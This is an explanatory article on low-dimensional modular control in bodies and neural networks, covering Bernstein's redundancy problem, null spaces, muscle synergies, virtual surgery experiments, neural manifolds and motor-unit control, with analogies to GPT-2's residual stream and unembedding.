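# Low-dimensional modular control of large neural networks

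## Redundancy and control in bodies and neural networks

Low-dimensional modular control is the idea that a system with a very large number of adjustable parts needs only a few controls, each acting on many parts at once. The idea comes from the study of movement. A human body has far more joints and muscles than it needs to reach for a cup, and in one theory the nervous system manages them by activating a small number of muscle groups as units (muscle synergies). Large neural networks, including those behind today's language models, contain billions of adjustable numbers, and some researchers hope to change a model's behaviour by adjusting only a few of these numbers or a few combinations of them. Movement scientists have argued for decades about what "a few controls" means and how to test for it, and several of their arguments apply to networks with little change.

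### Bernstein's problem

A degree of freedom is a quantity in a system that can vary independently: the angle of an elbow, the activation of one muscle, one number inside a network. How many a body has depends on where one counts. Lancaster University's *Degrees of freedom (or Bernstein’s) problem* gives the arm seven at the joints (three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one for the twist of the forearm, two at the wrist) and 26 at the muscles. For the whole body, Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky, in *Neural Control Principles*, cite a count from 1971: 147 joints, 244 degrees of freedom and more than 640 muscle compartments, or roughly three compartments for each degree of freedom. (The joints as listed add up to 238. The other six are presumably the position and orientation of the body as a whole.)

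The body has far more degrees of freedom than most tasks need. This is called redundancy, and it means that many settings give the same result. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* uses the standard example of pointing. The arm has seven degrees of freedom but the target has only three coordinates, so many postures put the fingertip in the right place.

Nikolai Bernstein (1896–1966), a Soviet physiologist who recorded the movements of workers, musicians and athletes, wrote in a 1947 book that the main problem of coordination lies "in overcoming the redundant degrees of freedom of a moving organ" (quoted by Prilutsky and Zatsiorsky). For any goal, the nervous system has to settle on one of the countless postures and muscle activations that would achieve it. Mechanics makes this harder, because a swinging upper arm also pushes the forearm. The same command to the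 muscles can therefore produce different movements, depending on the limb's starting position and speed, and different commands can produce the same movement. Bernstein concluded that accurate movement is impossible without constant correction from the senses.

Bernstein described motor coordination as turning the moving organ into a "controllable" system. Ting and Chvatal (2010), in *Decomposing Muscle Activity in Motor Tasks*, take the word to mean that coordinated muscle activity has predictable mechanical effects, which let a person perform a task reliably. This is a good standard for neural networks too. It requires predictable results but doesn't specify how many controls to use.

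Bernstein saw a benefit in redundancy. In his last paper, written in 1966 and reprinted by Meijer and Bongaardt (1998) in *Bernstein's Last Paper*, he wrote that redundancy allows a body to carry out numerous programs and also makes coordination necessary. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* raises a more basic doubt about whether redundancy is a problem for the nervous system, which could simply be wired to produce one solution. Only scientists would then have the problem of finding out which one. People vary their solutions, however, which is evidence against this possibility. In Bernstein's famous example, a blacksmith's hammer followed a more repeatable path than his body did, though the same article warns that the original report had problems.

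Latash (2012), in *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, objects to the word "redundancy" because it implies something to eliminate. He prefers "abundance" and calls it a luxury. For example, spare degrees of freedom let someone carrying a mug of coffee press a door handle with the elbow of the same arm without spilling. In a study of quick-draw pistol shooting, experimenters stretched a rubber band across the elbow joint, and most of the shooters still hit the target on their first attempt, without practice. The band mostly changed joint angles in combinations that did not affect the aim. Latash's view need not conflict with Bernstein's, because spare degrees of freedom burden a controller that has to specify all of them but help one that corrects only the combinations that affect the task.

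### A line of solutions

Latash's simplest example makes "the combinations that matter" exact. A person presses with two index fingers, and the two forces must add up to a fixed total, say 10 newtons:

y = x₁ + x₂ = 10

The pairs (5, 5), (3, 7) and (9, 1) all give a total of 10, as does every other point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 10. Moving by t along this line, in the direction (1, −1), makes one finger press harder by as much as the other eases off, so the total (x₁ + t) + (x₂ − t) is still 10. A move by t in the direction (1, 1) changes the total by 2t.

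An output's null space is the set of changes that do not affect it. For the total of the two forces, these are the multiples of (1, −1). Any change to the forces is the sum of a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. Raising x₁ alone by 2 is the change (2, 0), which equals (1, 1) plus (1, −1), and only the (1, 1) part changes the total. In general, n variables under m independent linear requirements can still vary in n − m dimensions. For the pointing arm, this is 7 − 3 = 4. However, joint angles affect the hand nonlinearly, so the equivalent postures form a curved surface and the null space differs from one posture to the next.

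Latash uses this split to measure control. The pair of forces varies from one attempt to the next, and he separates the variance along the line ("good", since it cannot affect the total) from the variance across it ("bad"). Random noise in the muscles should produce equal amounts of both. In experiments on a wide range of tasks, most of the variance lies along the line, which means that people keep the total steady while letting the individual forces vary.

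### The same arithmetic in a language model

Neuroscientists also find this redundancy in the brain, where one population of neurons passes signals to the next. *Constraints on neural redundancy* describes how different patterns of upstream activity can produce identical downstream activity, and suggests that this redundancy may let an animal prepare a movement without making it.

In an artificial network, x₁ and x₂ can be either weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed, or activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Either kind can be redundant. For example, suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, a and then b, and the task requires multiplying the signal by 6. Any point on the curve ab = 6 is a solution, such as a = 2 and b = 3, or a = 1 and b = 6.

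Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token from layer to layer. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the vector has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, points out in its notes that the final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the scores are also sums of contributions.

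A subspace is everything that one can build by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. Two independent directions give a plane, even inside a space of 768 dimensions. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. The matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) has rank one because it is the column (3, 1) times the row (1, 2). It maps any input (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 2x₂) times (3, 1), so every output lies on a single line. A full 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be described by one column and one row, which have 1,536 entries in total.

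The finger example applies here too. If h is the final vector and w is one word's output vector, the word's score is the dot product w · h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Changing h by d changes the score by w · d, which is zero whenever d is orthogonal to w (at right angles to it). In a toy model with two-number vectors, a word with output vector (1, 1) would have the score x₁ + x₂, and the harmless direction would again be (1, −1). In GPT-2, any one word has 767 independent harmless directions.

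These changes are harmless only for that word's score. They usually move the scores of other words, and since probabilities depend on all the scores together, the word can still become more or less likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 that leave every score nearly unchanged, which is surprising given that the model has 50,257 output vectors and only 768 dimensions. The paper used singular value decomposition to rank perpendicular directions by how strongly GPT-2's unembedding matrix amplifies them, and the amplification fell sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction. Some neurons send nearly all their output into these last few directions.

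Such neurons still affect the output because of a step called layer normalisation, which comes just before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by the spread of its entries. If a neuron adds enough length in the near-null directions to double the spread, everything else in the vector shrinks by half, and so do the scores. Two words with scores of 2 and 0 would have had probabilities of 88% and 12% (if they were the whole vocabulary); with scores of 1 and 0 they have 73% and 27%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) tested this by intervening on one such neuron in a larger GPT-2. The normalisation factor rose dramatically, the order of the words largely held, and the output became more uncertain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without layer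 normalisation, which lack this mechanism. A null space is therefore specific to a particular output at a particular step. These directions lie almost in the null space of the unembedding matrix, but changes along them strongly affect the model's confidence.

The guarantee weakens again at earlier layers. A change to the residual stream there may be orthogonal to a word's output vector, but every later layer takes the changed vector as input and applies nonlinear functions to it. The same change can therefore have no effect on one sentence and a considerable effect on another. Bernstein found the same problem in limbs, where the effect of a motor command depends on the limb's posture.

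### Three claims under one word

When researchers call a body or a network "low-dimensional", they may be making any of three claims.

- The summary claim: a few components reproduce most of the variation in recordings of the system. The test is reconstruction. One rebuilds the data from the components and measures the variance explained, preferably on recordings that played no part in the fitting.
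- The control claim: a few knobs suffice to bring a behaviour about and to suppress it. Testing this takes intervention, which means turning the knobs (for instance by adding a steering vector to a model's activations) and measuring the behaviour along with whatever else changes.
- The module claim: the system consists of a few parts, and changing or removing one has a limited and predictable effect on the rest. Here the test is prediction. A proposed set of parts should let someone say in advance which changes will come easily to the system and which will be hard or impossible.

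The summary claim is the easiest of the three to support, but it is weak evidence for control, even though people often treat it as evidence for the other two claims. In the finger example, suppose the forces vary over many trials with a standard deviation of 3 newtons along (1, −1) and 0.3 newtons perpendicular to it. The variances are 9 and 0.09, so a single component explains 99% of the variation. Changing the forces along that component has no effect on the total force. Changing the total requires a change along the perpendicular direction, which accounts for the remaining 1% of the variation and which an analyst might discard as noise.

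Real movements show the same pattern, according to Latash. *KINESIS* (2025), a study of simulated walking, notes that small errors in the muscle signals could ruin a task even when a few components fit those signals well. Similarly, in language models, the near-null directions of the unembedding account for a substantial portion of the residual stream's length but have little direct effect on the next word, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Researchers therefore have to measure a component's influence on the output separately from its size in the recordings.

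A good low-dimensional summary of the data doesn't establish that the nervous system uses modules. Anyone who keeps x₁ + x₂ at 10 will produce data close to a line, however the nervous system controls the fingers, because the task requires it. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) argues more generally that control must select from the actions that achieve the task, so finding few dimensions in recordings is unsurprising. The paper distinguishes descriptive synergies, which merely reflect that selection, from prescriptive ones, which the nervous system imposes as a strategy, and acknowledges that the two are difficult to tell apart. *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (2020) also questions the inference from few degrees of freedom in behaviour to low-dimensional activity in the brain.

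Even where modules exist, a decomposition that fits the data well may not recover them. Ting and Chvatal simulated two muscles driven by two fixed patterns, one with muscle 2 twice as active as muscle 1 and the other the reverse. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returned two components that accounted for 87% and 13% of the variability, but neither resembled the original patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative values, approximately recovered both. When the simulation used one pattern more than the other, the principal components rotated, although the patterns had not changed. One safeguard is to check whether the same components appear in other tasks. They did not in *Arnold* (2025), a single learned controller for several simulated muscle-driven bodies. Its muscle signals were low-dimensional within each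 task, but the subspaces did not transfer between tasks.

Control is also possible without modules. A command that pushes both fingers along (1, 1) sets the total force whether one nerve signal drives both fingers or each finger has its own. Conversely, a system could consist of a thousand modules that each need a separate signal, in which case a small set of controls would not be enough.

Removing a part is the oldest way to look for modules. Salatiello (2026), in *From Modules to Movement*, recounts the case of Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after surgery on his temporal lobes but could still form new motor memories. Salatiello adds that the damage in such classic cases later proved wider than doctors first believed, and that intact regions may compensate for a missing one. It therefore helps to test a behaviour that the proposed wiring would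 make difficult. For example, an experimenter can ask a person pressing with two fingers to press harder with the left and more softly with the right. If each finger has its own signal, this is easy. If a single signal drives both, the person will struggle, even if they can set the total force accurately. The equivalent test for a network is to predict from the proposed parts which behaviours a small change to one part should alter separately and which should be hard to alter separately, and then to make the change.

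## Muscle synergies and the tests of whether the nervous system uses them

Muscle synergies are the best-known candidates for modules in the control of movement. A muscle synergy is a fixed pattern of relative activation across several muscles, and a single signal scales the whole pattern up or down. A nervous system with five synergies could drive nineteen muscles with five signals. Researchers routinely extract synergies from recordings, but showing that the nervous system issues its commands in these units is much harder. In the most persuasive attempt so far, researchers altered the effect of each muscle and measured how quickly people relearned a simple task.

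### From recordings to synergies

Studies of muscle synergies start with electromyography (EMG), which records muscles' electrical activity through electrodes on the skin or needles in the muscle. Rectifying and smoothing the signals gives one non-negative curve per muscle. These curves form the rows of a matrix M, with one column for each moment. In *Evaluation of Matrix Factorisation Approaches for Muscle Synergy Extraction*, Ebied, Kinney-Lang and colleagues (2018) used recordings from ten electrodes sampled 100 times a second, so five seconds of a wrist movement fill a matrix of 10 rows and 500 columns.

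The next step is to account for every column with the same few patterns. For a single moment the model is

m = Wc

where m lists the activation of each muscle, each column of W is one synergy, and c lists how strongly the nervous system recruits each synergy at that moment. Take four muscles and two synergies, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Recruiting them with c = (3, 2) gives the muscle activations (3, 3, 2, 2). Only c changes from moment to moment, so these synergies can never activate muscle 1 without activating muscle 2 just as much.

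Researchers have to estimate both W and c from M. Non-negative matrix factorisation starts with guesses for W and for C, the matrix whose columns are the recruitment vectors for all moments. It then repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the difference between M and WC, keeping every entry at zero or above. It stops at a local minimum, where no small adjustment improves the fit, so a different starting guess may lead to a different answer. The non-negative constraint suits muscles because they can pull but cannot push. In Ting and Chvatal's simulation, this method approximately recovered two patterns that principal components analysis had missed.

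Ebied and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They simulated four synergies, drove them with activation curves from real recordings, added noise and varied the number of electrodes from four to twelve. Non-negative matrix factorisation did best of the four methods they compared, provided there were more electrodes than synergies. Recovery was also better when each synergy involved only some of the muscles. Nobody can run this check on real muscles, because the true synergies, if there are any, are unknown.

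In a more elaborate model, each synergy has its own time course for every muscle, and the nervous system can start the whole pattern earlier or later. Ebied and colleagues report that most recent studies use the simpler model above.

The factorisation returns however many synergies the researcher asks for, so the researcher has to choose the number, usually based on variance explained. Suppose the recorded activations are (3, 1, 2, 2). The closest fit using the two synergies above is (2, 2, 2, 2), which is 1 too low for muscle 1 and 1 too high for muscle 2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared activations to 18, so the fit explains 1 − 2/18, or 89%. (Some studies subtract each muscle's mean first, which changes the percentage.) Niyo and Valero-Cuevas (2024), in *A Commentary on Latash*, give 80%, 90% and 95% as examples of the thresholds in use. For this one pattern, a researcher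 with an 80% threshold would accept two synergies, while a researcher with a 95% threshold would add a third.

The number of synergies is low whatever the threshold. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, cite 5 synergies for 19 muscles in human reaching, 6 for 16 muscles in human posture and 4 for 15 muscles in balancing cats. They also list the natural leg movements of frogs as having this low-dimensional structure. Ebied and colleagues cite three synergies that accounted for 81% of the variability in grasping monkeys. For the hind limbs of cats, they cite four synergies that reproduced 95% of the data in one study and five that accounted for 80% in another.

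The two cat studies show that the number of synergies means little on its own. The larger set of synergies explained less of the data, presumably because the studies differed in the cats' tasks and the muscles recorded. *Modularity in motor control*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes evidence from Steele and colleagues that the number and choice of muscles change the result. It also describes a proposal by de Rugy and colleagues to judge synergies by the errors they cause in the task. Niyo and Valero-Cuevas add that the variance below the threshold isn't necessarily noise. They call the patterns in it "fine synergies" and think they can carry information about behaviour.

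### Synergies in a cadaver's finger

A controller that treated every muscle separately could also produce low synergy counts. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas showed this with index fingers from cadavers, which had no working nervous system to group the muscles.

They attached the finger's seven tendons to motors, which kept each tendon taut, and moved the fingertip at random while recording how much each tendon lengthened or shortened. Then they calculated the EMG a living finger would produce if each muscle independently resisted stretching, becoming active when it lengthened and staying silent when it shortened. Two principal components accounted for more than 80% of the simulated activity in every finger and posture, although nothing in the calculation linked one muscle to another.

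The explanation is geometric. Joint angles determine the lengths of all the muscles that cross the joints, and for small movements the relation is approximately linear. If a limb moves in two dimensions, its muscle lengths therefore vary in only two dimensions, whether it has seven muscles or forty-four. The simulated activity spreads into a few more dimensions because a shortening muscle's activity stops at zero instead of becoming negative. In a model of the human leg with 44 muscles, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas displaced the foot by 10 centimetres in 16 directions, and five components explained 80% of the activity.

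The same five components also fitted the simulated activity in a wide range of other leg postures, even though every muscle in the model acted independently. This result undermines a common argument for synergies, which treats their recurrence across postures as a sign that they come from the nervous system.

Pushing without moving also constrains muscle activation. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas fixed the fingertip to a force sensor and pulled the tendons in all 128 on-off combinations to measure the force each tendon contributes. From this they computed every muscle activation pattern that would produce a given fingertip force. They pooled the patterns for 16 directions, and as few as two components explained more than 80% of the variance in seven muscles. The ratio of components to muscles (2 out of 7, or 0.29) is close to the ratios in human reaching (5 out of 19, or 0.26) and in the cats (4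 out of 15, or 0.27).

The result was weaker for the leg. In a simplified model with 14 muscles, the mechanics of pushing left so much freedom that seven components were needed to explain 80% of the variance. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas accept that their argument could not easily explain much lower counts from a pushing leg. They want each experiment to be compared with a mechanical model of the same limb and task. Alternatively, an experimenter could ask people to produce forces in every direction and at every strength the limb can generate. The task would then no longer restrict the muscle patterns, so any remaining restriction would come from the nervous system. They concede that this might take too long and tire the participants.

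### Descriptive and prescriptive synergies

Researchers disagree about whether synergies are merely descriptive or also prescriptive, meaning that the nervous system imposes them. Niyo and Valero-Cuevas treat any synergy found by factorisation as only descriptive until a researcher either shows that it results directly from how the nervous system controls the muscles or identifies the circuits that produce it.

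The Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a robot hand described in *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological and Robotic Grasp* (Valero-Cuevas and Santello, 2017), has a synergy that is certainly prescriptive. Its designers started from the postures that people adopt when they grasp imagined objects. The first few principal components explained over half of the variance in those postures, and the designers used one motor to move several fingers together along the main pattern. Since the hand has no other motor, its controller has to use that pattern. The people who supplied the postures can move their fingers in other ways, and we can't tell from the recordings whether their nervous systems use the pattern as a unit. Valero-Cuevas and Santello also suspect that the robot grasps well partly because its flexible fingers adapt passively to each object, and not only because of the synergy.

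Some evidence suggests that synergies arise from neural circuits. Ebied and colleagues summarise experiments on frogs, rats and cats in which researchers stimulated the spinal cord at two sites at once. The response was a weighted sum of the responses to each site alone, as expected if the cord contains units whose outputs add together. In frogs, chemical stimulation of the cord produced muscle patterns that a smaller set of synergies could reproduce. Task demands can't explain these results, because the animals had no task. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas object that stimulation may not evoke every muscle pattern the animal can produce.

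*The neural origin of muscle synergies* (2013), a reply to Kutch and Valero-Cuevas, cites evidence from child development. Newborns already have a few basic patterns of leg activity, and toddlers mainly add new ones while slowly adjusting the timing of all of them. Evidence from stroke is harder to interpret. Some patients have similar synergies in the affected and unaffected arms, which could mean that the synergies reside below the damaged part of the brain. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas reply that the two arms also have similar mechanics.

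The best evidence against synergies comes from the hand. *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* (2023) describes earlier experiments on the index finger in which muscle activity varied in ways that did not affect the task and did not resemble synergies. Its own recordings of the arm yielded a small number of synergies, some shared by pushing and reaching, and it concludes that they have a neural basis. The leg model calls this kind of evidence into question. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* (2013) reported no real consensus on whether the nervous system uses synergies, and more recordings of ordinary behaviour would probably not have produced one.

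### Virtual surgeries

Until 2013, the case for synergies as a strategy of the nervous system rested mainly on low-dimensional recordings, according to *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013). That year, Denise Berger, Andrea d'Avella and colleagues published an experiment that tested a prediction about learning. If a surgeon moved the tendons of an arm so that the muscles pulled in new directions, the patient would have to relearn how to use it. The project page at the University of British Columbia (2013), where part of the team worked, states the prediction that if the controller is truly modular, rearrangements incompatible with the synergies must be harder to learn than compatible ones.

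The surgery was virtual. As Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, recount, participants tensed their muscles without moving, and a computer converted their EMG into a force on a cursor, which they had to steer to a target. The conversion has the form

f = Hm

where m is again the list of muscle activations, f is the force and H gives the direction and strength of each muscle's push. Changing H in the software has the same effect on the cursor as moving the tendons.

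A one-dimensional example shows why some changes should be harder than others. Suppose four muscles push a cursor to the right (positive) or left (negative), and the nervous system has only the synergies (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

| | H (force of each muscle alone) | Force of (1, 1, 0, 0) | Force of (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 |
| Compatible surgery | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
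| Incompatible surgery | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

After the compatible surgery, each synergy still works but pushes the cursor in the opposite direction from before, so the person only has to swap them. After the incompatible surgery, each synergy activates one muscle that pushes right and one that pushes left. These cancel, so no combination of the synergies can move the cursor. The individual muscles can still move it as well as before, since muscles 1 and 3 push right and muscles 2 and 4 push left.

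For a controller that sets each muscle separately, the incompatible surgery should be no harder than the compatible one. A rightward force of 2 requires the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) before surgery, (0, 0, 1, 1) after the compatible surgery, and (1, 0, 1, 0) after the incompatible surgery. All four muscles therefore have to change after the compatible surgery, but only muscles 2 and 3 after the incompatible one, which might even make it easier for this controller. The real procedure removes this imbalance by using surgeries that require about the same average change in muscle activity.

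The incompatible H is also orthogonal to the original one, because 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Before surgery, (1, −1, 1, −1) was therefore in the null space, so changing the muscle activations along it did not affect the cursor. After surgery, it is the only direction that affects the task, and the synergies cannot reach it.

The real task was two-dimensional, and the experimenters estimated synergies for each of the eight participants. After an incompatible surgery, the synergies could no longer produce forces in every direction, although the individual muscles could. Participants made 288 attempts under each surgery, the same number as the simulated learners of Dal'Bello and colleagues, who had 36 rounds of eight targets. Errors in the cursor's initial direction fell more slowly after incompatible surgeries than after compatible ones. The original synergies also fit the participants' muscle activity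 less well over time, a sign that people had begun to use new patterns. When the experimenters restored the normal mapping, participants made larger errors after compatible surgeries than after incompatible ones. Such aftereffects are typical of adaptation that happens without deliberate strategy.

This is much better evidence for modules than a low module count, because the limb and the task were equally permissive after both surgeries. Dal'Bello and colleagues also cite 2023 simulations in which Barradas and colleagues applied virtual surgeries to controllers with and without synergies. Controllers with synergies adapted more slowly to incompatible surgeries than to compatible ones, while those without synergies could adapt slightly faster to the incompatible ones. The human result matches that of the controllers with synergies.

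Some doubts remain because the study had only eight participants and the surgeries depended on estimates of each person's synergies. Participants also found compatible surgeries harder than a simple force that disturbed the cursor, even though recruiting the same synergies in new ways should have been enough for both. Dal'Bello and colleagues suggest that muscle activity outside the estimated synergies contributed to the task. Habit is another possibility, since people who have tensed two muscles together for decades might be slow to separate them even if no circuit links them. However, a habit that resists change over hundreds of attempts would behave like a module for most practical purposes.

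People can eventually form new muscle patterns, so synergies seem to make some skills slow to learn but not impossible. *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke* (2024), from the group that invented the surgeries, describes the poor results after incompatible surgeries as failures to learn, but compares the problem to learning a new motor skill. In a follow-up experiment that Dal'Bello and colleagues cite, the new patterns persisted when participants moved on to a compatible surgery and did not interfere with the original task.

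Other studies examined changes that existing synergies can handle. In *Consistent visuomotor adaptations and generalizations can be achieved through different rotations*, people adapted to a display that rotated the direction of their movements. Four synergies from the start of the experiment explained over 90% of the variance in their muscle activity throughout, so participants had adapted by recruiting the same synergies differently. *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* (2026) followed two monkeys after a real tendon transfer. Four synergies accounted for over 80% of the variance, and they remained stable while the animals adapted by changing their activation. Both results fit the theory, but neither is as demanding a test as an incompatible surgery, after which the existing synergies cannot meet the requirements of the task.

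### A model that learns recruitment and structure

Dal'Bello and colleagues built a computer model to work out how people might learn after a virtual surgery. The simulated learner can change three things: how strongly it recruits each synergy for a given target, the composition of the synergies, and its estimate of H, called a forward model because it predicts the force that a muscle pattern will produce. Each has its own learning rate, which sets how large a correction the learner makes after an error. In the main simulation, the rates were 0.05 for recruitment, 0.05 for the synergies and 0.25 for the forward model.

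The four-muscle example illustrates one of these corrections, ignoring noise and the model's small penalty on effort. After the incompatible surgery, the learner aims for a force of 2 and recruits the synergy (1, 1, 0, 0) at strength 1. This puts no force on the cursor, so the error is −2. The synergy would produce no force at any strength, so the only useful correction is to change the synergy itself.

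The model changes each muscle's entry in proportion to the error, the recruitment and that muscle's entry in H. With a rate of 0.05, the change is 0.1 (0.05 × 2 × 1) times (1, −1, 1, −1). The synergy becomes (1.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), since the model sets negative entries to zero. This produces a force of 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.3. Recruiting the synergy more strongly now moves the cursor in the right direction, so the two kinds of learning help each other. In the simulations, errors after an incompatible surgery did not fall when only recruitment changed. They fell modestly when only the synergies changed, and faster when both did.

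The example so far assumes that the learner knows the new H, but a real learner starts with the old one, (1, 1, −1, −1), and would change the synergy to (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0). The muscles would work harder, but there would still be no force on the cursor. In simulations where the forward model never changed, muscle activity grew and the error ended up higher than at the start.

The synergies make the new H hard to learn. If muscles 1 and 2 are always equally active and the cursor does not move, the learner can tell that they cancel each other but not which one pushes right. To find out, the learner needs attempts in which the two muscles' activity differs. In the model, random noise in each muscle produces such attempts, and errors after incompatible surgeries fell faster with noise than without it.

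One simulation gave the learner a perfect forward model from the moment of surgery. Errors then fell as quickly after an incompatible surgery as after a compatible one. This changes the usual explanation of the human result, that people adjust recruitment quickly and synergies slowly. Without the perfect forward model, the learner was slow to adapt to incompatible surgeries even though it had the same learning rate for recruitment and synergies. It was slow mainly because its estimate of H was wrong, and its synergies limited the muscle patterns it produced, which made the estimate hard to correct. If people are similar, practice that forces them to activate muscles in unusual combinations might speed up learning considerably.

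The model agrees with human data only qualitatively. It has ten muscles, five synergies and a two-dimensional force, and Dal'Bello and colleagues averaged results over 16 randomly generated versions. They tried five values for each learning rate and chose the combination partly because it reproduced the difference between the two surgeries, so the slower learning is not an independent prediction. The original synergies fit less well during incompatible surgeries, as they do in people, but the fit declines less than in the experiments and recovers more slowly afterwards.

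Dal'Bello and colleagues offer several explanations for the mismatch. Participants reacted more slowly after incompatible surgeries, which suggests deliberate strategies that the model lacks. People can also correct a movement during an attempt, whereas the model issues one command per attempt. Participants may also have had synergies that the baseline task did not reveal, although adding synergies to the model did not reproduce the large decline. The simulations show that a modular learner could produce the human pattern of results, but they don't establish that people learn this way.

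### Inside and outside the neural manifold

Experiments on monkeys have applied the same logic to the motor cortex, a brain region that sends commands towards the muscles. They use a brain-computer interface, in which electrodes record many neurons and a program called a decoder converts their activity into the movement of a cursor. The decoder plays the role of H. The main advantage, according to *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, is that the recorded neurons are the only input to the decoder and the experimenter knows exactly how each one affects the cursor. With muscles, the experimenter has to estimate the natural mapping and may miss muscles that contribute.

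During a familiar task, the activity of many neurons stays within a small region of the patterns that would be possible if each neuron varied independently. Neuroscientists call this region the neural manifold. Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two neurons that always fire at equal rates, x₁ = x₂, and a decoder sets the cursor's velocity to x₁ + x₂ minus a constant. If a new decoder reverses the sign of the velocity, the monkey has to use each existing pattern for the opposite target, and the activity stays within the manifold. A decoder based on x₁ − x₂ requires one neuron to fire faster than the other, which takes the activity outside the manifold.

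In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues gave monkeys decoders of both kinds. The monkeys learned changes within the manifold more readily than changes outside it. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites the experiment as evidence that animals can adapt their motor cortex activity to a new decoder. *Emerging ideas and tools* concludes from such studies that the neural manifold seems to determine which motor skills are easy or difficult to learn. As with virtual surgeries, the evidence is a difference in learning between two tasks that look alike on the screen.

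An objection similar to the biomechanical one applies here. *Neural manifold under plasticity* notes that most experiments use low-dimensional tasks, which may bias the observed neural activity. A monkey moving a cursor on a flat screen may not have needed its other activity patterns. Its difficulty producing activity outside the manifold might therefore reflect unfamiliarity with those patterns in that task rather than a fixed limit of the cortex.

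*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) examined the distinction in an artificial network that learned to reach eight targets arranged around a centre. The experimenters then changed the readout of the network's activity without changing its internal connections. Rotating the readout within the manifold did not disrupt performance, but rotating it out of the manifold did. Errors were higher outside the manifold whether or not the simulation confined the network's activity to it. Poor performance after such a change therefore does not by itself prove that a network cannot leave its manifold. The stronger evidence in the monkey experiments is how learning proceeds after the change.

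### Control below the level of a muscle

Synergy analysis treats each muscle as having one level of activation. But a muscle contains hundreds of motor units, each consisting of a nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it activates. According to the standard account, the brain can't choose which motor units to activate. It sends one common drive to the whole muscle, and as the drive increases, the units become active in a fixed order, from smallest to largest. This account is also a low-dimensional theory of control, since one signal controls hundreds of units.

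Marshall, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible neural control of motor units*, tested whether the nervous system can control motor units flexibly in a rhesus macaque. The monkey pushed against a force sensor to steer a Pac-Man icon along a path of dots, while fine wires in a muscle recorded between 3 and 21 motor units at a time. Some paths required a force that rose slowly over four seconds, and others required forces that oscillated up to three times a second.

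If a single common drive controls all the units, more drive can never make a unit less active, although each unit may respond in its own way. A common drive therefore cannot explain one unit speeding up from 10 to 18 spikes a second while another slows from 20 to 15 (apart from small differences in timing, for which the analysis allowed). The smallest correction that would make these rates consistent with a common drive is to raise the second unit's rate by 5 spikes a second, and Marshall and colleagues used this correction as their measure of the violation.

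Violations were common. In one session, three of seven units stayed silent during the slow increase in force but fired strongly during the fast oscillation. Over the 14 sessions with varied forces, Marshall and colleagues had to discard an average of 6.4 out of 9.6 units before the rest fitted a single drive. Changing the shoulder's angle, and so the muscle's length, also changed which units the monkey used. A plausible reason for this flexibility is that large units produce brief forces, which suit a force that must fall quickly, while small units give a steadier force when it changes slowly.

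Stimulating the motor cortex produced similar results. Two electrodes 400 micrometres apart activated different motor units in the same chest muscle, and in 13 of 18 sessions the units' relative activity depended on which electrode was used. The brain can therefore control activity at a finer level than the whole muscle, although Marshall and colleagues could not tell whether each cortical site controls a few units or a large group.

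They also estimated that 16 and 18 units from the triceps required about four to six drives, the number at which their model's error fell to zero. There were fewer drives than units, so the activity was still low-dimensional in the sense of the summary claim. But synergy studies find a similar number of signals for a whole limb, and these units came from part of one muscle. Ordinary EMG adds together the activity of many motor units, which can hide these differences. Dal'Bello and colleagues similarly note that high-density recordings have found synergies among motor neurons, some of which may not show up in standard muscle recordings.

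A controller with so many drives needs enough independent signals to supply them. Marshall and colleagues recorded 881 neurons in the monkey's motor cortex during the same task, and 33 principal components captured 85% of the variance. They also tested whether the smaller components, which a conventional analysis would have ignored, repeated across two halves of the trials. The first 60 components had a correlation above 0.7 between the halves, and about 200 repeated better than chance. Simulated populations with 150 independent signals lost reliability faster than the real one, which suggests that the cortex had more than 150 degrees of freedom in this task.

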